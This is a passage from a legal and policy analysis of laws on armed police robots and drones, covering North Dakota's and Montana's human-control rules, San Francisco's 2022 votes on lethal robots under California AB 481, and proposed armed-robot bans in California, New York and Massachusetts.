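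It is also hard to prove that a weapon "cannot be activated autonomously." The phrase concerns what the weapon is able to do, so a robot whose software can fire by itself seems to be illegal even if the department has switched that feature off. That is a sensible precaution, because a setting can change by mistake or in an update. But the law does not provide for anyone to inspect the robot, so most departments would have to rely on the manufacturer's word.

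### One operator and several machines

The FAA already lets some police pilots fly up to four unarmed drones at once. North Dakota's law does not limit how many armed machines one person may control.

The department has probably complied if the operator fires each weapon with a separate command. An officer watching four screens may miss that a man on one of them has dropped his knife, but this carelessness does not make the weapon autonomous. If the weapon injures the man, he would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, and a court could well find it unreasonable to use force without looking properly.

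The department's position is weaker if one command covers the whole group. An operator might tell four drones to pepper-spray the people blocking a gate and leave the software to decide which drone sprays whom. No person would have decided to spray any particular individual, so the operator does not seem to have "direct" control of each weapon. A department might reply that an officer who throws a tear gas canister into a crowd does not choose individuals either. Police have long used gas that way, and a court might accept the comparison for gas but reject it for a weapon that strikes one person at a time, such as a stun gun or a beanbag round.

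### A lost signal

Radio signals can fail, particularly inside buildings, and many drones then fly home or hover on their own. North Dakota's law allows this because its control requirements apply to the weapon, not to the movement of the machine carrying it. A robot with a loaded rifle may legally keep driving itself through a house after its operator loses contact, but it may not fire, since nobody is controlling the weapon. The law does not require the weapon to lock when the signal drops, though a department's policy could.

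A delayed signal is more troublesome than a lost one. Suppose the operator sees a man raise a gun and presses the button, but the robot receives the command half a second late. A running person covers about eight feet in that time. If the man drops the gun or a hostage crosses in front of him during the delay, the robot still fires. The statute appears to allow the shot because the operator chose to fire. If the robot instead stored the command and carried it out on reconnecting a minute later, the shot would be much harder to defend as "directly controlled." Designing the robot to discard any command older than a fraction of a second would largely prevent both problems, but the law does not require this.

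A bomb on a timer raises the same issue even when the radio works, because it explodes when nobody is touching the controls. If officers set a thirty-second timer on a bomb-carrying robot, the department would argue that a person activated the weapon by starting the clock. But no one could stop the explosion if the suspect surrendered after twenty seconds, and it is doubtful that anyone would be controlling the weapon at that point. Dallas police detonated their charge on command, which avoids this difficulty.

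### A drone that steers itself into someone

North Dakota's requirement of a human decision covers machines that "deploy" a weapon. Unless an unarmed drone itself counts as a weapon, a police agency could let software decide to fly it into a fleeing man's back to knock him down.

The statute defines a less than lethal weapon so loosely that the definition might include the drone itself. It covers any "designed and manufactured object" that does not create a substantial risk of serious injury when a trained person uses it. Read literally, that includes ordinary objects such as clipboards. A court would almost certainly limit the definition to things that people use to subdue others, and on that reading a drone might become a weapon when police use it to knock a man over. The department would respond that a drone cannot deploy itself. The argument against the department is stronger if the maker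 built the drone for ramming, because the drone then has a weapon's purpose as well as its effect.

The written policy requirement does apply, because it covers force by any drone, armed or not. The department would at least have to decide in advance who may authorize a collision. New York's S3049 would prohibit the collision because it could cause injury.

If the software accidentally steers the machine into the man while following him, even the policy requirement probably does not apply, since no one used force. The man could sue for negligence, but *Brower* would make a Fourth Amendment claim difficult.

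### Montana's rule on human review

The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) requires human review when an artificial intelligence system produces a recommendation or decision for a state or local government body that could affect a person's rights, duties, privileges or immunities. The law does not mention weapons or robots. The reviewer must be a "human in an appropriate responsible position" who can reject or change the recommendation or decision. That person must be a state officer or public employee, have reasonable training in what such systems can and cannot do, and be "in a position to modify or reject" the particular use of the system.

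The law appears to cover the police. It exempts officers investigating crimes from some of its rules on disclosing the use of AI, an exemption they would need only if the law applied to them. It does not exempt them from human review, and a recommendation to shoot someone plainly affects that person's rights.

In the warehouse, Montana's law, unlike North Dakota's, would require the operator to know how the recognition software tends to fail and to have a real opportunity to overrule it. An officer who has a fraction of a second to respond to a red box, or who has orders to fire whenever one appears, would hardly have that opportunity.

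Montana's law was written with ordinary government decisions in mind, which limits its use for weapons. It does not specify when the review must take place. Because officials cannot reverse a shooting as they can a wrongly denied license, the only sensible reading for a weapon is that review must come before it fires. A department could object that legislators never meant the law to govern split-second force. The law also covers only systems based on machine learning, so a gun that fires when a simple heat sensor detects a body would fall outside it. North Dakota's ban on autonomous activation, by contrast, applies to any robot that meets its definition, however crude the trigger.

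The two laws also differ on who the human may be. North Dakota requires a human to control the weapon, but that person does not have to be a police officer or even a public employee. If a department's policy allowed it, an employee of the robot's manufacturer could fire the weapon from an office in another state. That employee could not serve as the reviewer under Montana's law.

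## City councils and police armed robots

California has no statute on when police may use force with a robot, and in 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted it. But since 2022, Assembly Bill 481, which Newsom signed in September 2021, has required California police to get approval from local officials, usually elected ones, before using most drones and ground robots for any purpose. By the end of 2022, the requirement had led Oakland and San Francisco to debate in public whether police should be able to kill someone with a robot.

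### What AB 481 requires

AB 481 regulates "military equipment," a misleading term because the equipment does not have to come from the armed forces or resemble theirs, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024). The definition in the State of California's *Government Code Section 7070* begins with "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles," so it covers a bomb-disposal robot with no weapon. It also lists "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind." A self-driving robot may not be "remotely piloted," but the second phrase would cover it if it carried a weapon. The act exempts general equipment that the federal Defense Logistics Agency does not control, and a police department might argue that an ordinary consumer drone is exempt.

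A police department first writes a policy that must describe, for each model, what the equipment can do, what it costs, what officers may use it for, which rules apply and what training operators need. The policy must also identify who oversees compliance and explain how the public can complain. The department posts the draft online at least 30 days before any public hearing.

The governing body then considers the policy in an open meeting and hears public comment. The governing body is the city council for most police departments and the county board of supervisors for a sheriff. It may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative to the equipment would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect the public's safety and civil rights. It must also find that any purchase is cost-effective and that the department followed its previous policy or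 corrected its lapses. It approves the policy by passing an ordinance, which is a local law.

Every year the department must report how it used each type of equipment, what complaints it received and whether anyone broke the policy. It must hold a public meeting within 30 days of releasing the report. The council then votes on whether to renew its approval. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, the council must either withdraw approval for it or change the policy.

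Police also need approval to borrow equipment, accept it as a gift, or use equipment they already own for a new purpose. The act has no exception for emergencies. A California department could lawfully turn a bomb robot into a weapon during a standoff, as Dallas police did in 2016, only if its approved policy already allowed it.

AB 481 sets no penalty for departments that ignore it. A policy has to describe legally enforceable sanctions only "if applicable." State police agencies must publish a policy and send it to the governor, but no elected body votes on it.

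Departments had until May 1, 2022, to begin seeking approval for equipment they already owned. If the council did not approve a department's proposed policy within 180 days of receiving it, the department had to stop using the equipment. Robots came before councils in 2022 because of that deadline, although cities had owned them for years.

### Oakland's disrupter

Oakland police discussed their draft policy with the department's civilian oversight council. They talked about a robot-mounted disrupter that uses a blank shotgun shell to fire a jet of water. Police acknowledged that they could load it with live rounds in an emergency, according to Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site.

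The admission shows why a list of equipment is not enough. A resident reading Oakland's inventory would have seen a bomb-disposal tool, but an officer can turn it into a shotgun by changing the shell. A council that wants to prevent this has to regulate how police use the device and what they load into it.

In October 2022, Oakland police withdrew a proposal that would have let them kill with robots. After public opposition, they chose pepper spray instead, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). The department said it hoped to pursue the lethal option later, which would require the city's approval. The city has apparently never voted on the question.

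### San Francisco's draft policy

Mission Local reported that San Francisco police had 17 ground robots, 12 of them working, and had never used one to attack anyone. One was the same model that Dallas police used in 2016. The department's first draft policy did not mention using robots for force, so only its general rules on force would have applied.

Supervisor Aaron Peskin chaired the committee that reviewed the draft for the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council. He added the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any ..." A week later, police replaced it with wording that allowed deadly force by robot when the risk to someone's life was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available to SFPD." The new wording was muddled because it weighed a risk against an option instead of against another risk.

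Peskin said he accepted the clause because the department had made the case that deadly force might sometimes be the only option. The committee sent the policy to the full board on November 14.

On November 29 the supervisors tightened the clause. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorize the robot's use. The board then passed the policy 8 to 3, with Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton opposed, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022). Because officers could skip the alternatives by concluding that they would fail, the main new safeguard was approval by a senior officer.

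### The arguments

The San Francisco Police Department made its case two days later in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). Chief William Scott called robots a last resort and said mass violence was becoming more common. The department had no plans to put guns on robots. In an extreme case, a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building where an armed person was threatening lives, and the blast might disorient, incapacitate or kill that person.

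Police also cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, an article by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that opposes police militarization. Las Vegas is a weak example because the gunman fired for about ten minutes and had killed himself by the time officers entered his hotel room, so a bomb-carrying robot would probably have arrived too late. Dallas is a better example for the department because that standoff lasted for hours and the gunman was still dangerous.

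Opponents argued that distance makes killing easier. Jennifer Tu of AFSC told Mission Local that there is "a really big difference" between hurting someone in front of you and hurting someone through a screen. AFSC added that between 2013 and 2021 San Francisco police were 9.7 times as likely to kill Black people as white people, and predicted that robots would make the problem worse. The figure is a good reason to be wary of giving the department new ways to kill, but it does not show how robots would affect the disparity. Tifanei Moyer, a civil rights lawyer, objected that police could "execute citizens without a trial, jury, or judge," though that objection applies to any police killing.

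Preston complained to the board that the public had not had enough time to comment. AB 481's 30-day posting rule is supposed to prevent this, but police added the deadly-force clause while the committee was reviewing the draft, and the supervisors rewrote it on the day they voted. The act does not specify whether a department must post a policy again after such changes.

### The reversal

On December 5, Preston, Ronen and Walton joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. The next day the board took up the policy for a second vote.

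Peskin first moved to delete the wording that the board had added a week earlier. The motion passed 6 to 5, with Ronen and Walton voting no even though they opposed lethal robots. Deleting those words alone would apparently have left the police department's original clause in place. The supervisors unanimously canceled that vote, and Peskin offered a new motion that also added a ban: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." It passed 8 to 3, with Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani opposed. The full equipment policy, including the ban, then passed 11 to 0. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record both votes. The 11-to-0 vote explains why some news reports described the ban itself as unanimous.

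Five supervisors had changed sides: Peskin, Connie Chan, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Officials who still wanted to allow lethal robots argued that nothing substantive had changed in a week. The arguments about robots were indeed the same, but the first vote had attracted national attention, and many more residents now knew what the board had approved.

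The board gave the ordinance final approval on December 13 by 10 votes to 1, with Dorsey opposed. It had also sent a copy of the measure, covering only drones and ground robots, back to Peskin's committee so supervisors could later consider allowing lethal robots in limited cases. The ban is still in the policy on the police department's website.

AB 481 deserves much of the credit for the debate. San Francisco police had owned robots since at least 2010, but they wrote their first rule on using robots for force because the act required a policy. Hearings do not guarantee scrutiny, however, as eight supervisors voted to allow lethal robots even after the committee had considered the policy at several meetings. AFSC, which had lobbied against the plan for months, found that most elected officials in both conservative and liberal areas of California defer to the police unless residents organize.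 AFSC is an advocate, but San Francisco's two votes support its account.

Because AB 481 calls for an ordinance, which required two votes, the supervisors had to vote again a week after the first vote made the news. If one vote had been enough, opponents would have had to persuade the board to reconsider a final decision.

### What the San Francisco ban leaves out

The ban covers only deadly force. Peskin's original sentence would have barred police from using robots to apply any force to a person, including pepper spray and stun guns. Under the rule that passed, police could argue that robots may use less-lethal weapons, because the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* allows robots in arrests, searches under a warrant and emergencies without listing what they may do. But the best answer is that a robot with pepper spray is a weaponized vehicle. The policy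 states that the department has no such vehicles, so police would need a new vote to acquire one.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers every explosive. In its 2022 statement, the department classed the charge a robot would carry as an "intermediate" force option, to be moved into the most serious category only if someone is badly hurt or killed. An officer could therefore argue that a charge meant to stun a gunman is not a "deadly force option." That argument should fail, because the department conceded in the same statement that the charge could kill and required the chief or a senior deputy to approve it as potentially deadly force. Still, a ban on using robots to deliver explosives near people would have avoided the question.

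The policy lists the department's two robot-mounted disrupters among its breaching tools, which police use to get through doors. It allows all of these tools in hostage rescues and encounters with barricaded suspects. The ban on deadly force by robot would still prohibit officers from firing a disrupter at a hostage-taker to kill him.

San Francisco's ban is in the part of the policy on ground robots and does not cover drones. The EFF argues that other cities should go further, because the ban omits both drones and less-lethal force. The San Francisco Police Department restricts armed drones through its own rules. Its *Department Drone Policy Unit Order Issued to Technical Services Unit (TSU) (24-01)* (May 2024) forbids officers to equip drones "with weapons of any kind" or use them as a force option. The order is stricter than the ban on ground robots, but a lieutenant issued it, and a later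 order could change it without the publicity of a board vote.

The San Francisco Police Department may replace its earlier drone order with one that has more authority. The draft, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), would apply to the whole department and let officers fly drones in nearly any situation where the department could send an officer, but not "as a force option." It omits the earlier order's separate ban on attaching weapons. In September 2026 the Police Commission, a civilian board that oversees the department, postponed a decision because of objections to the draft's surveillance provisions. It planned to return to the draft on October 14, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026).

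Even if police dropped both rules, AB 481 would still require the department to get the supervisors' approval before acquiring an armed drone, though that protection depends on police following the act.

### Whether police follow the rules

San Francisco police have not always met AB 481's requirements on time. They posted their first annual report in June 2024, though it was due by January, according to AFSC's *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*. The May 2024 order put the department's first six drones into service, but the supervisors did not approve a drone policy until September 24, when they passed the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance approving the Police Department's inventory and policy* (2024).

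The department reported about 1,122 drone deployments from January to August 2025, some of them for patrol. The ACLU of Northern California, the public defender's office and 13 community groups complained that the supervisors had not authorized drones for patrol, 48 Hills reported. The department's own audit found no violations.

These disputes concern surveillance, and nobody has accused San Francisco police of arming a drone. They still matter for armed robots because the same department would report on any use of force, and the same board would have to decide whether to believe the report. The supervisors can refuse to renew their approval, but that could take useful equipment out of service along with the equipment police misused. In July 2025 they accepted the report for 2024 and authorized the department to keep using its equipment (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Resolution approving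 the San Francisco Police Department's Use of Equipment Policy*, 2025).

The reports help show how much the ban limits police. In 2025 officers sent small throwable robots into high-risk operations seven times, without injuries or complaints, and used their other ground robots only in training, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Nothing in the report suggests officers needed a lethal robot that year, but one year is little evidence about an event as rare as the Dallas standoff.

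Annual review also makes the ban easy to undo. A future board could allow lethal robots by ordinary vote, perhaps soon after a mass shooting, when the police department's argument would be most persuasive. The department would still have to make that argument in public.

### New York City

New York City police do not need City Council approval for their robots. They began testing Spot, a leased robot dog, in late 2020, and videos of it at a Bronx crime scene and a Manhattan public housing building drew heavy criticism in early 2021. The department ended the lease that April. Mayor Eric Adams brought Spot back in April 2023, and police paid for it with forfeited money.

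A 2020 New York City law requires police to publish a policy on each surveillance technology and accept public comments, but the City Council does not vote on those policies. Public pressure led the police to end their lease of a robot dog in 2021 without a council vote. No rule prevented a new mayor from reversing that decision alone. In San Francisco, the mayor could not lift the ban on deadly force by police robots without the Board of Supervisors' approval.

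Introduction 871, which New York City Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced on April 30, 2026, would bar police from using armed robots or threatening to use them (New York City Council, *Prohibiting the police department from using a robot armed with a weapon*, 2026). It would also prohibit using any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause physical injury." The city's 2021 proposal set a higher threshold of death or serious injury, so the new bill would cover more cases in which police use a robot to ram someone or knock them down.

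Introduction 871 is broader than San Francisco's ban because it covers armed robots whether or not their weapons are lethal. It would also be more durable because it would not depend on an equipment policy that comes up for renewal every year. The bill went to the council's Committee on Public Safety and appears to still be there. The council's session runs through 2029, so the bill could still pass.

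### Gaps between cities and agencies

San Francisco was the first city to ban police from using robots for deadly force, according to the EFF, and few others seem to have followed it. AFSC credits residents of Santa Cruz, Richmond and Oakland with winning limits on police equipment, though not bans on armed robots. Tu told Mission Local in 2022 that most California departments' policies did not appear to mention using robots for force. Where a policy doesn't mention it, only general restrictions apply, and the city council may have approved the policy without realizing that it did not rule out lethal robots.

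AB 481 requires police to get their own council's approval before they work with another agency that uses military equipment in the city. San Francisco police therefore could not get around a local ban by asking a neighboring department to bring an armed robot.

A ban in a police department's policy does not bind every officer in the city. San Francisco's sheriff runs a separate department, which needs its own policy under AB 481. Police forces for transit systems, school districts and public universities answer to their own boards. The Highway Patrol needs no local vote, and a city cannot tell federal agencies such as ICE how to use force.

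San Francisco's police may not use a robot to kill a man with a rifle who has barricaded himself in a house. In neighboring Daly City, whether police could do so would depend on what the city council had approved. Neither city's policy would limit federal agents who surrounded the house because he was wanted on federal charges.

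## Bills to ban armed robots for everyone

A general ban would put San Francisco and Daly City under the same rule, and it would apply to private owners and companies as well as police. No state has enacted one that covers both drones and ground robots. California's legislature passed a general ban in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The Massachusetts House passed one in May 2026, and it appears to still be in a Senate committee.

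Hardly any legislators in either state voted against these bills. The serious dispute has been over the police exemption, which says when police may still use an armed robot.

### Offenses and penalties

The three proposals with the clearest records forbid much the same acts but punish them very differently.

| Bill | Acts forbidden | Penalty for a first offense | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2681 | Making, modifying, selling, transferring or operating an armed robot | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Passed both houses; vetoed September 22, 2024 |
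| New York S3133 and A399 | The same acts, and equipping or using one | Civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 | In committee in early 2026 |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | The same acts as in California, and possessing one | 18 months to 5 years in jail or prison | Passed the House in May 2026; in Senate committee |

Someone who fixed a can of pepper spray to a small ground robot and drove it around the yard might have had to pay $100 under the California bill. In Massachusetts, a judge would have to impose at least 18 months of incarceration, with no suspended sentence, probation or parole during that time. A second offense would carry five to seven years, and a fourth would carry ten to fifteen.

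The Massachusetts penalties match those for carrying a gun without a license. That makes sense for a robot armed with a pistol, but it is much harder to defend for one armed with pepper spray, which most adults in the state may carry without a license.

Massachusetts's bill forbids possession, so it also covers an armed robot that its owner never switches on. It has no grace period for people who already own one. Once the law took effect, they could not lawfully keep or sell the armed robot, so they would have to remove the weapon beforehand.

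New York's bill has made little progress. Senators introduced S3133 in January 2025, and it was back in committee a year later, according to BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025). The Assembly's version, A399, was also in committee. Both versions expire at the end of 2026. According to BillTrack50's summary, the proposal exempts defense companies, developers of technology to counter armed robots, and officials doing certain tasks. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, told Popular Science that the bill was an "important step" but that police surveillance by robot needed more attention.

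Arkansas's HB 1504 failed on the House floor in April 2025. Popular Science described a Montana proposal that would go further than New York's by covering everyone, including local police. The proposal does not appear to have become law, and Montana's legislature does not meet again in regular session until January 2027.

### The California veto

Assemblymember Akilah Weber introduced AB 2681 in February 2024. Weber pointed to viral videos of drones and robots that fired guns at targets or dropped training grenades on willing participants, and worried that viewers would think it was acceptable to arm their own. The first version set fines of $5,000 to $25,000. Legislators cut the fines twice and added exemptions for film props that fire blanks and for research at California universities, according to the versions of the bill on CalMatters.

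From the start, the bill let government officials operate a robot with a weapon or disrupter for bomb disposal and related training, or to destroy property when someone faced an imminent, deadly threat. Police groups wanted a broader exemption, and an amendment of August 20 gave them one for three days. It exempted every "governmental entity" and let companies build armed robots for any government customer. Under that version, a California police department could have used a robot with a rifle, even one that fired by itself, without breaking the ban.

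The drafters had left the narrower clause on explosives and property in the text, so the Senate's staff analysis listed an exemption for all governmental entities but also concluded that police could use armed robots only in the cases that clause covered. On August 23 another amendment removed the broad exemption, and only the Defense Department and its contractors kept their exemption.

The California Police Chiefs Association then opposed the bill, complaining that legislators had exempted police after months of talks with the sponsor, Boston Dynamics, "only to have those amendments reversed days later." The bill still passed with no votes against it, but 18 of the Assembly's 80 members did not vote on final passage, and 17 of those had voted yes in May. Some were probably absent in the rush at the end of the session, but California legislators also often withhold a vote to avoid openly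 opposing a bill.

Newsom vetoed AB 2681 on September 22. He supported a ban for the public but objected that the bill would stop police from using remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects. Police Magazine observed that he was repeating the police lobby's argument almost word for word. Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature almost never overrides vetoes and did not override this one.

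Newsom's stated objection was much narrower than the exemption that legislators had added and then removed. His example involved an armed suspect, a less-lethal weapon and a human operator. An exemption limited to those facts would have met his objection and still kept guns, bombs and autonomous weapons off police robots. The legislature had instead gone in three days from exempting government entirely to exempting little beyond bomb disposal. The successor bill, SB 93, died in committee.

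### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reports. In 2024 a committee sent one to the House budget committee three weeks before formal sessions ended, and it went no further. The next version came out of committee in October 2025. The budget committee replaced it with H.5444 on May 19, 2026, and the House passed that text the next day by 155 votes to 1.

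The only opponent was John Gaskey, a Republican from Carver, who did not speak on the bill. Representative Brian Murray filed a floor amendment on unmanned aircraft but withdrew it, so the House passed the committee's wording unchanged.

H.5444 exempts the Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard and defense companies working within a Defense Department contract. Defense companies may seek a waiver from the state attorney general for work outside their contracts. Anyone else may seek one only for educational or entertainment purposes, or to develop or test technology to counter the unauthorized arming of robots.

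The Massachusetts bill sets no criteria for waivers and leaves the details to regulations that the attorney general must write. A film studio that wanted a prop robot with a working weapon would have to apply for a waiver, and the organizer of a robot-fighting league might have to as well. California's bill automatically exempted film props that fire blanks and most competition robots. It also exempted companies seeking their first Defense Department contract if they had registered as federal contractors. The Massachusetts bill does not define a defense company, so a startup without a contract would be wise to get a waiver before building a prototype. A homeowner or private security firm that wanted a pepper-spray robot for protection would have no grounds to request one.

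A separate offense covers using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or restrain someone. The maximum for a first offense is two and a half years in jail and a $1,000 fine. A repeat offender could get ten years in prison.

The bill exempts the military but not the FBI or ICE. Its police exemption uses a state definition of law enforcement agency that appears to cover only state and local police and the police of certain private institutions. Under the bill's text, an ICE officer who operated an armed robot in Boston would commit a felony. But federal law would probably protect an officer doing what a federal agency had lawfully authorized, because states generally cannot punish federal officers for carrying out their duties.

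### What Massachusetts police could do with an armed robot

The text lets police possess or operate an armed robot "to destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives or suspected explosives." They may also use one to destroy property if someone is in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. The last exception covers training, testing and development.

None of these allows force against a person. If a man were holding hostages in an apartment, police could use a robot to blow the door off, but not to shoot him, shock him or fill the room with tear gas. The Dallas killing and the Lubbock SWAT team's use of a robot to put gas into a motel room would both have been crimes under this bill.

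The bill mentions an imminent threat only as a condition for destroying property, but readers of several accounts could reasonably suppose that it lets a robot shoot a gunman who is about to kill someone. The Gazette reported that police could still use armed robots for "bomb disposal or imminent threats." An overview by the law firm Mintz, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, also mentions emergencies involving imminent threats. A summary from the Massachusetts Legislature is broader still and describes police as exempt when performing their duties.

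California's clause was nearly identical, with exceptions for police about as wide as those in Massachusetts, yet the police press described it the opposite way. Putman reported in *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones* that the ban would have applied to law enforcement, under a headline saying that it made no exceptions for police. If H.5444 reached Governor Maura Healey, police could raise all the objections that persuaded Newsom to veto California's bill.

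Police could argue that the Massachusetts weapons ban does not apply to them. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' October 2025 draft covered any person, "whether or not acting under color of law," meaning whether or not the person was using official authority. H.5444 dropped those words from the weapons ban but kept them in the offense of threatening, harassing or restraining someone. An officer on trial could say that legislators removed them to exempt police from the ban.

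That argument should fail, because police would hardly need permission to use armed robots on bombs if they could already use them on anyone. But courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and an 18-month mandatory sentence would give a judge reason to look for such doubt. The Senate could remove it by restoring the phrase.

The exemption's training clause is also flawed. It covers training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)," but clause (iii) is the training clause itself. Read literally, it would let police train to destroy property with an armed robot but not to dispose of bombs with one. A court would almost certainly treat this as a numbering mistake.

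The exemption also lets police possess and operate armed robots, but it does not mention selling robots to them. A company that sold a department a robot with a shotgun for breaching doors would commit a crime unless it was a defense company with a waiver. The exemption does not mention modifying robots either, and an officer who bolted the shotgun on would be doing that. Robots with only a disrupter would avoid these problems if a court decided that a disrupter is not a weapon.

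A more troubling risk is that police could injure someone and claim they meant only to destroy property. Massachusetts officers could set off a breaching charge, like the one San Francisco police described in 2022, beside a wall with a gunman behind it and say the wall was the target. A jury would have to decide what they intended. The exemption could prevent this by barring police from destroying property where they expect the blast to injure someone.

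Even without such a trick, an officer who used an armed robot to save a hostage's life might never face charges. A prosecutor could decline the case, and the officer could argue that breaking the law was necessary to prevent a greater harm.

### Warrants, reports and lawsuits

Representative Michael Day, who presented the bill, told the House that police would need a warrant to send a drone or robot anywhere an officer would need one to enter. The October draft did require this, but H.5444 applies the warrant rule only to a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon or disrupter technology." An ordinary police drone has neither, so the rule would not cover most of the flights that worry privacy advocates. The Fourth Amendment would still apply to those flights.

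The reporting rule also became narrower. Under the October draft, police would have had to report every use of any robot to the state's public safety office. Under H.5444, they would report quarterly, and only on robots with a weapon or disrupter, giving the target, the purpose, the permitted reason and whether they had a warrant. The state would publish the reports once a year, so later legislators could see how often police relied on the exemption for destroying property.

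The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organization, helped promote the original bill. The ACLU of Massachusetts praised that version for requiring a warrant before a robot entered private property, except in emergencies, and for making information about police robots public. The House kept the weapons ban and dropped most of the rest.

The Massachusetts bill would let any individual sue over a violation and recover attorney's fees if they win. The North Dakota police lobby had fought hard to keep a similar right out of that state's law. The right would be most useful against private owners and sellers, because Massachusetts courts usually require clear wording before they let people sue the government, and the bill does not name police departments as possible defendants. A judge might infer that the bill allows suits against police because only police have to get warrants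 and file reports, but it would be safer for the bill to say so.

### How wide the police exemption should be

The police chiefs' association opposed AB 2681 with the example of a gunman who has already hurt someone and is hiding in a building with his weapon. It argued that the ban would force officers to expose themselves to gunfire to use a flash-bang or similar device, which a robot could deliver without putting anyone at risk.

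The argument is strongest for tear gas and flash-bangs in a closed room. A robot with a camera can find the suspect, check for children and put a canister where it will be effective. An officer firing a canister through a window from behind a car cannot see what it hits, so the robot may be safer for the suspect too.

The association understated the options police would have under the bans. Officers could still use an unarmed robot to look inside, open a door or carry in a phone. They could also fire gas from cover, or wait. These alternatives can take longer and sometimes work less well, but the bans would not require anyone to walk into gunfire.

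The EFF argues that police should not put any weapon, lethal or not, on a robot or drone, whether a person or software controls it. Its main reason is mission creep, the tendency of police to find new uses for equipment they acquired for a narrow purpose. A department that buys a gas-launching robot for barricaded gunmen will also have it available during protests and evictions, and its chief will have to decide whether to use it. The ACLU of Florida cites the Dallas killing and a rifle-carrying robot marketed to the military as signs that armed police robots are a realistic prospect.

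North Dakota's statute partly supports the EFF's worry, because it lets police use less-lethal robot weapons in far more situations than the armed standoffs police usually cite. But police have used armed robots so seldom that there is little evidence of abuse, and a ban would have little effect on police work in an ordinary year.

H.5444 includes much of what the EFF asked lawmakers for in June 2026. It covers drones and ground robots in one law and includes less-lethal weapons, but it lacks the group's proposed rule against any bodily harm by robot. The EFF also wants cities not to buy armed robots at all, while H.5444 lets police keep them for breaching doors. The law would be hardest to follow in a hostage standoff, where an officer could have a loaded robot at the scene but be forbidden to aim it at the hostage-taker.

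A legislature that accepts Newsom's example could write it into the exemption by requiring a person at the controls, a less-lethal weapon and an armed suspect who poses an immediate danger. It could also require a supervisor's approval and a public report. This would probably satisfy police in the cases they describe, but not the EFF, because police would own robots armed for use against people and would be the first to judge whether a suspect met the conditions.

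The choice depends mostly on how much legislators trust such conditions to hold. The conditions are easier to enforce when police rarely use the weapon and must report its use than when its use becomes routine. That favors a narrow exemption with an expiration date, which would make police return to the legislature with a record of what they had done.

### Why robot makers support the bans

Robot makers have been among the strongest supporters of these bills. AB 2681's backers included Boston Dynamics, the drone software company DroneDeploy, the trade group Silicon Valley Robotics and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the main American trade group for drones and robots. Boston Dynamics, AUVSI and MassRobotics, a Boston robotics center, testified for the Senate version of the Massachusetts bill in July 2025, according to Mintz.

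Their public reason is that armed robots would erode people's trust in robots generally. Weber warned that images of armed robots walking the streets would damage companies whose machines are supposed to help people. AUVSI told legislators that when it pictures wide commercial use of robots, "weapons are not a part of that picture," apart from a few users such as the military. A warehouse or hospital is less likely to welcome a robot dog if its workers have seen a video of one firing a gun.

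The bans would also do little harm to these companies' business. Boston Dynamics already forbids customers to arm its robots, and AUVSI's defense members would keep their military contracts. A company's rules bind only its customers, and the joint pledge several makers signed in 2022 binds only the signers, but a law would also bind rivals willing to sell armed machines and people who buy robots secondhand.

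The bills also allow for testing. A company that wants its robots to detect an attached gun and shut down has to attach one to test this. California's bill would have let developers do so without permission, while the Massachusetts bill would require a waiver.

Robot makers and civil-liberties groups both support restricting armed robots, but they agree less on whether police should be exempt. According to Governing, the ACLU's Massachusetts chapter and Boston Dynamics both advocated for the state's earlier bill. AUVSI praised AB 2681 for "preserving the proper carveouts" for the military and law enforcement, while the EFF wants police to have no armed robots. Boston Dynamics sells unarmed robots to police, and H.5444 would barely affect those sales because its warrant and reporting rules now cover only robots with a weapon or disrupter. It is unclear whether robot makers asked for the narrower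 rules.

### The gun-rights objection

Gun-rights advocates object that a general ban makes it a crime to own a lawful pistol mounted on a robot, even if nobody is hurt or threatened. The objection is strongest against Massachusetts's bill, which applies inside the home, carries mandatory jail time and has no exception for self-defense. A Second Amendment claim to own such a robot is a separate matter and would probably fail unless the courts widen the right.

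Gun-rights groups have had little visible effect on these bills so far. CalMatters lists none among the organizations that took a position on AB 2681. Gaskey gave no reason for voting against the Massachusetts bill, and he was also the only member to vote against a bill on screening newborns for a virus that day. Gun owners may see no need to defend a product that hardly anyone owns. That could change if a company began selling robots for home defense, or if the Supreme Court's pending rifle cases gave owners a stronger claim.

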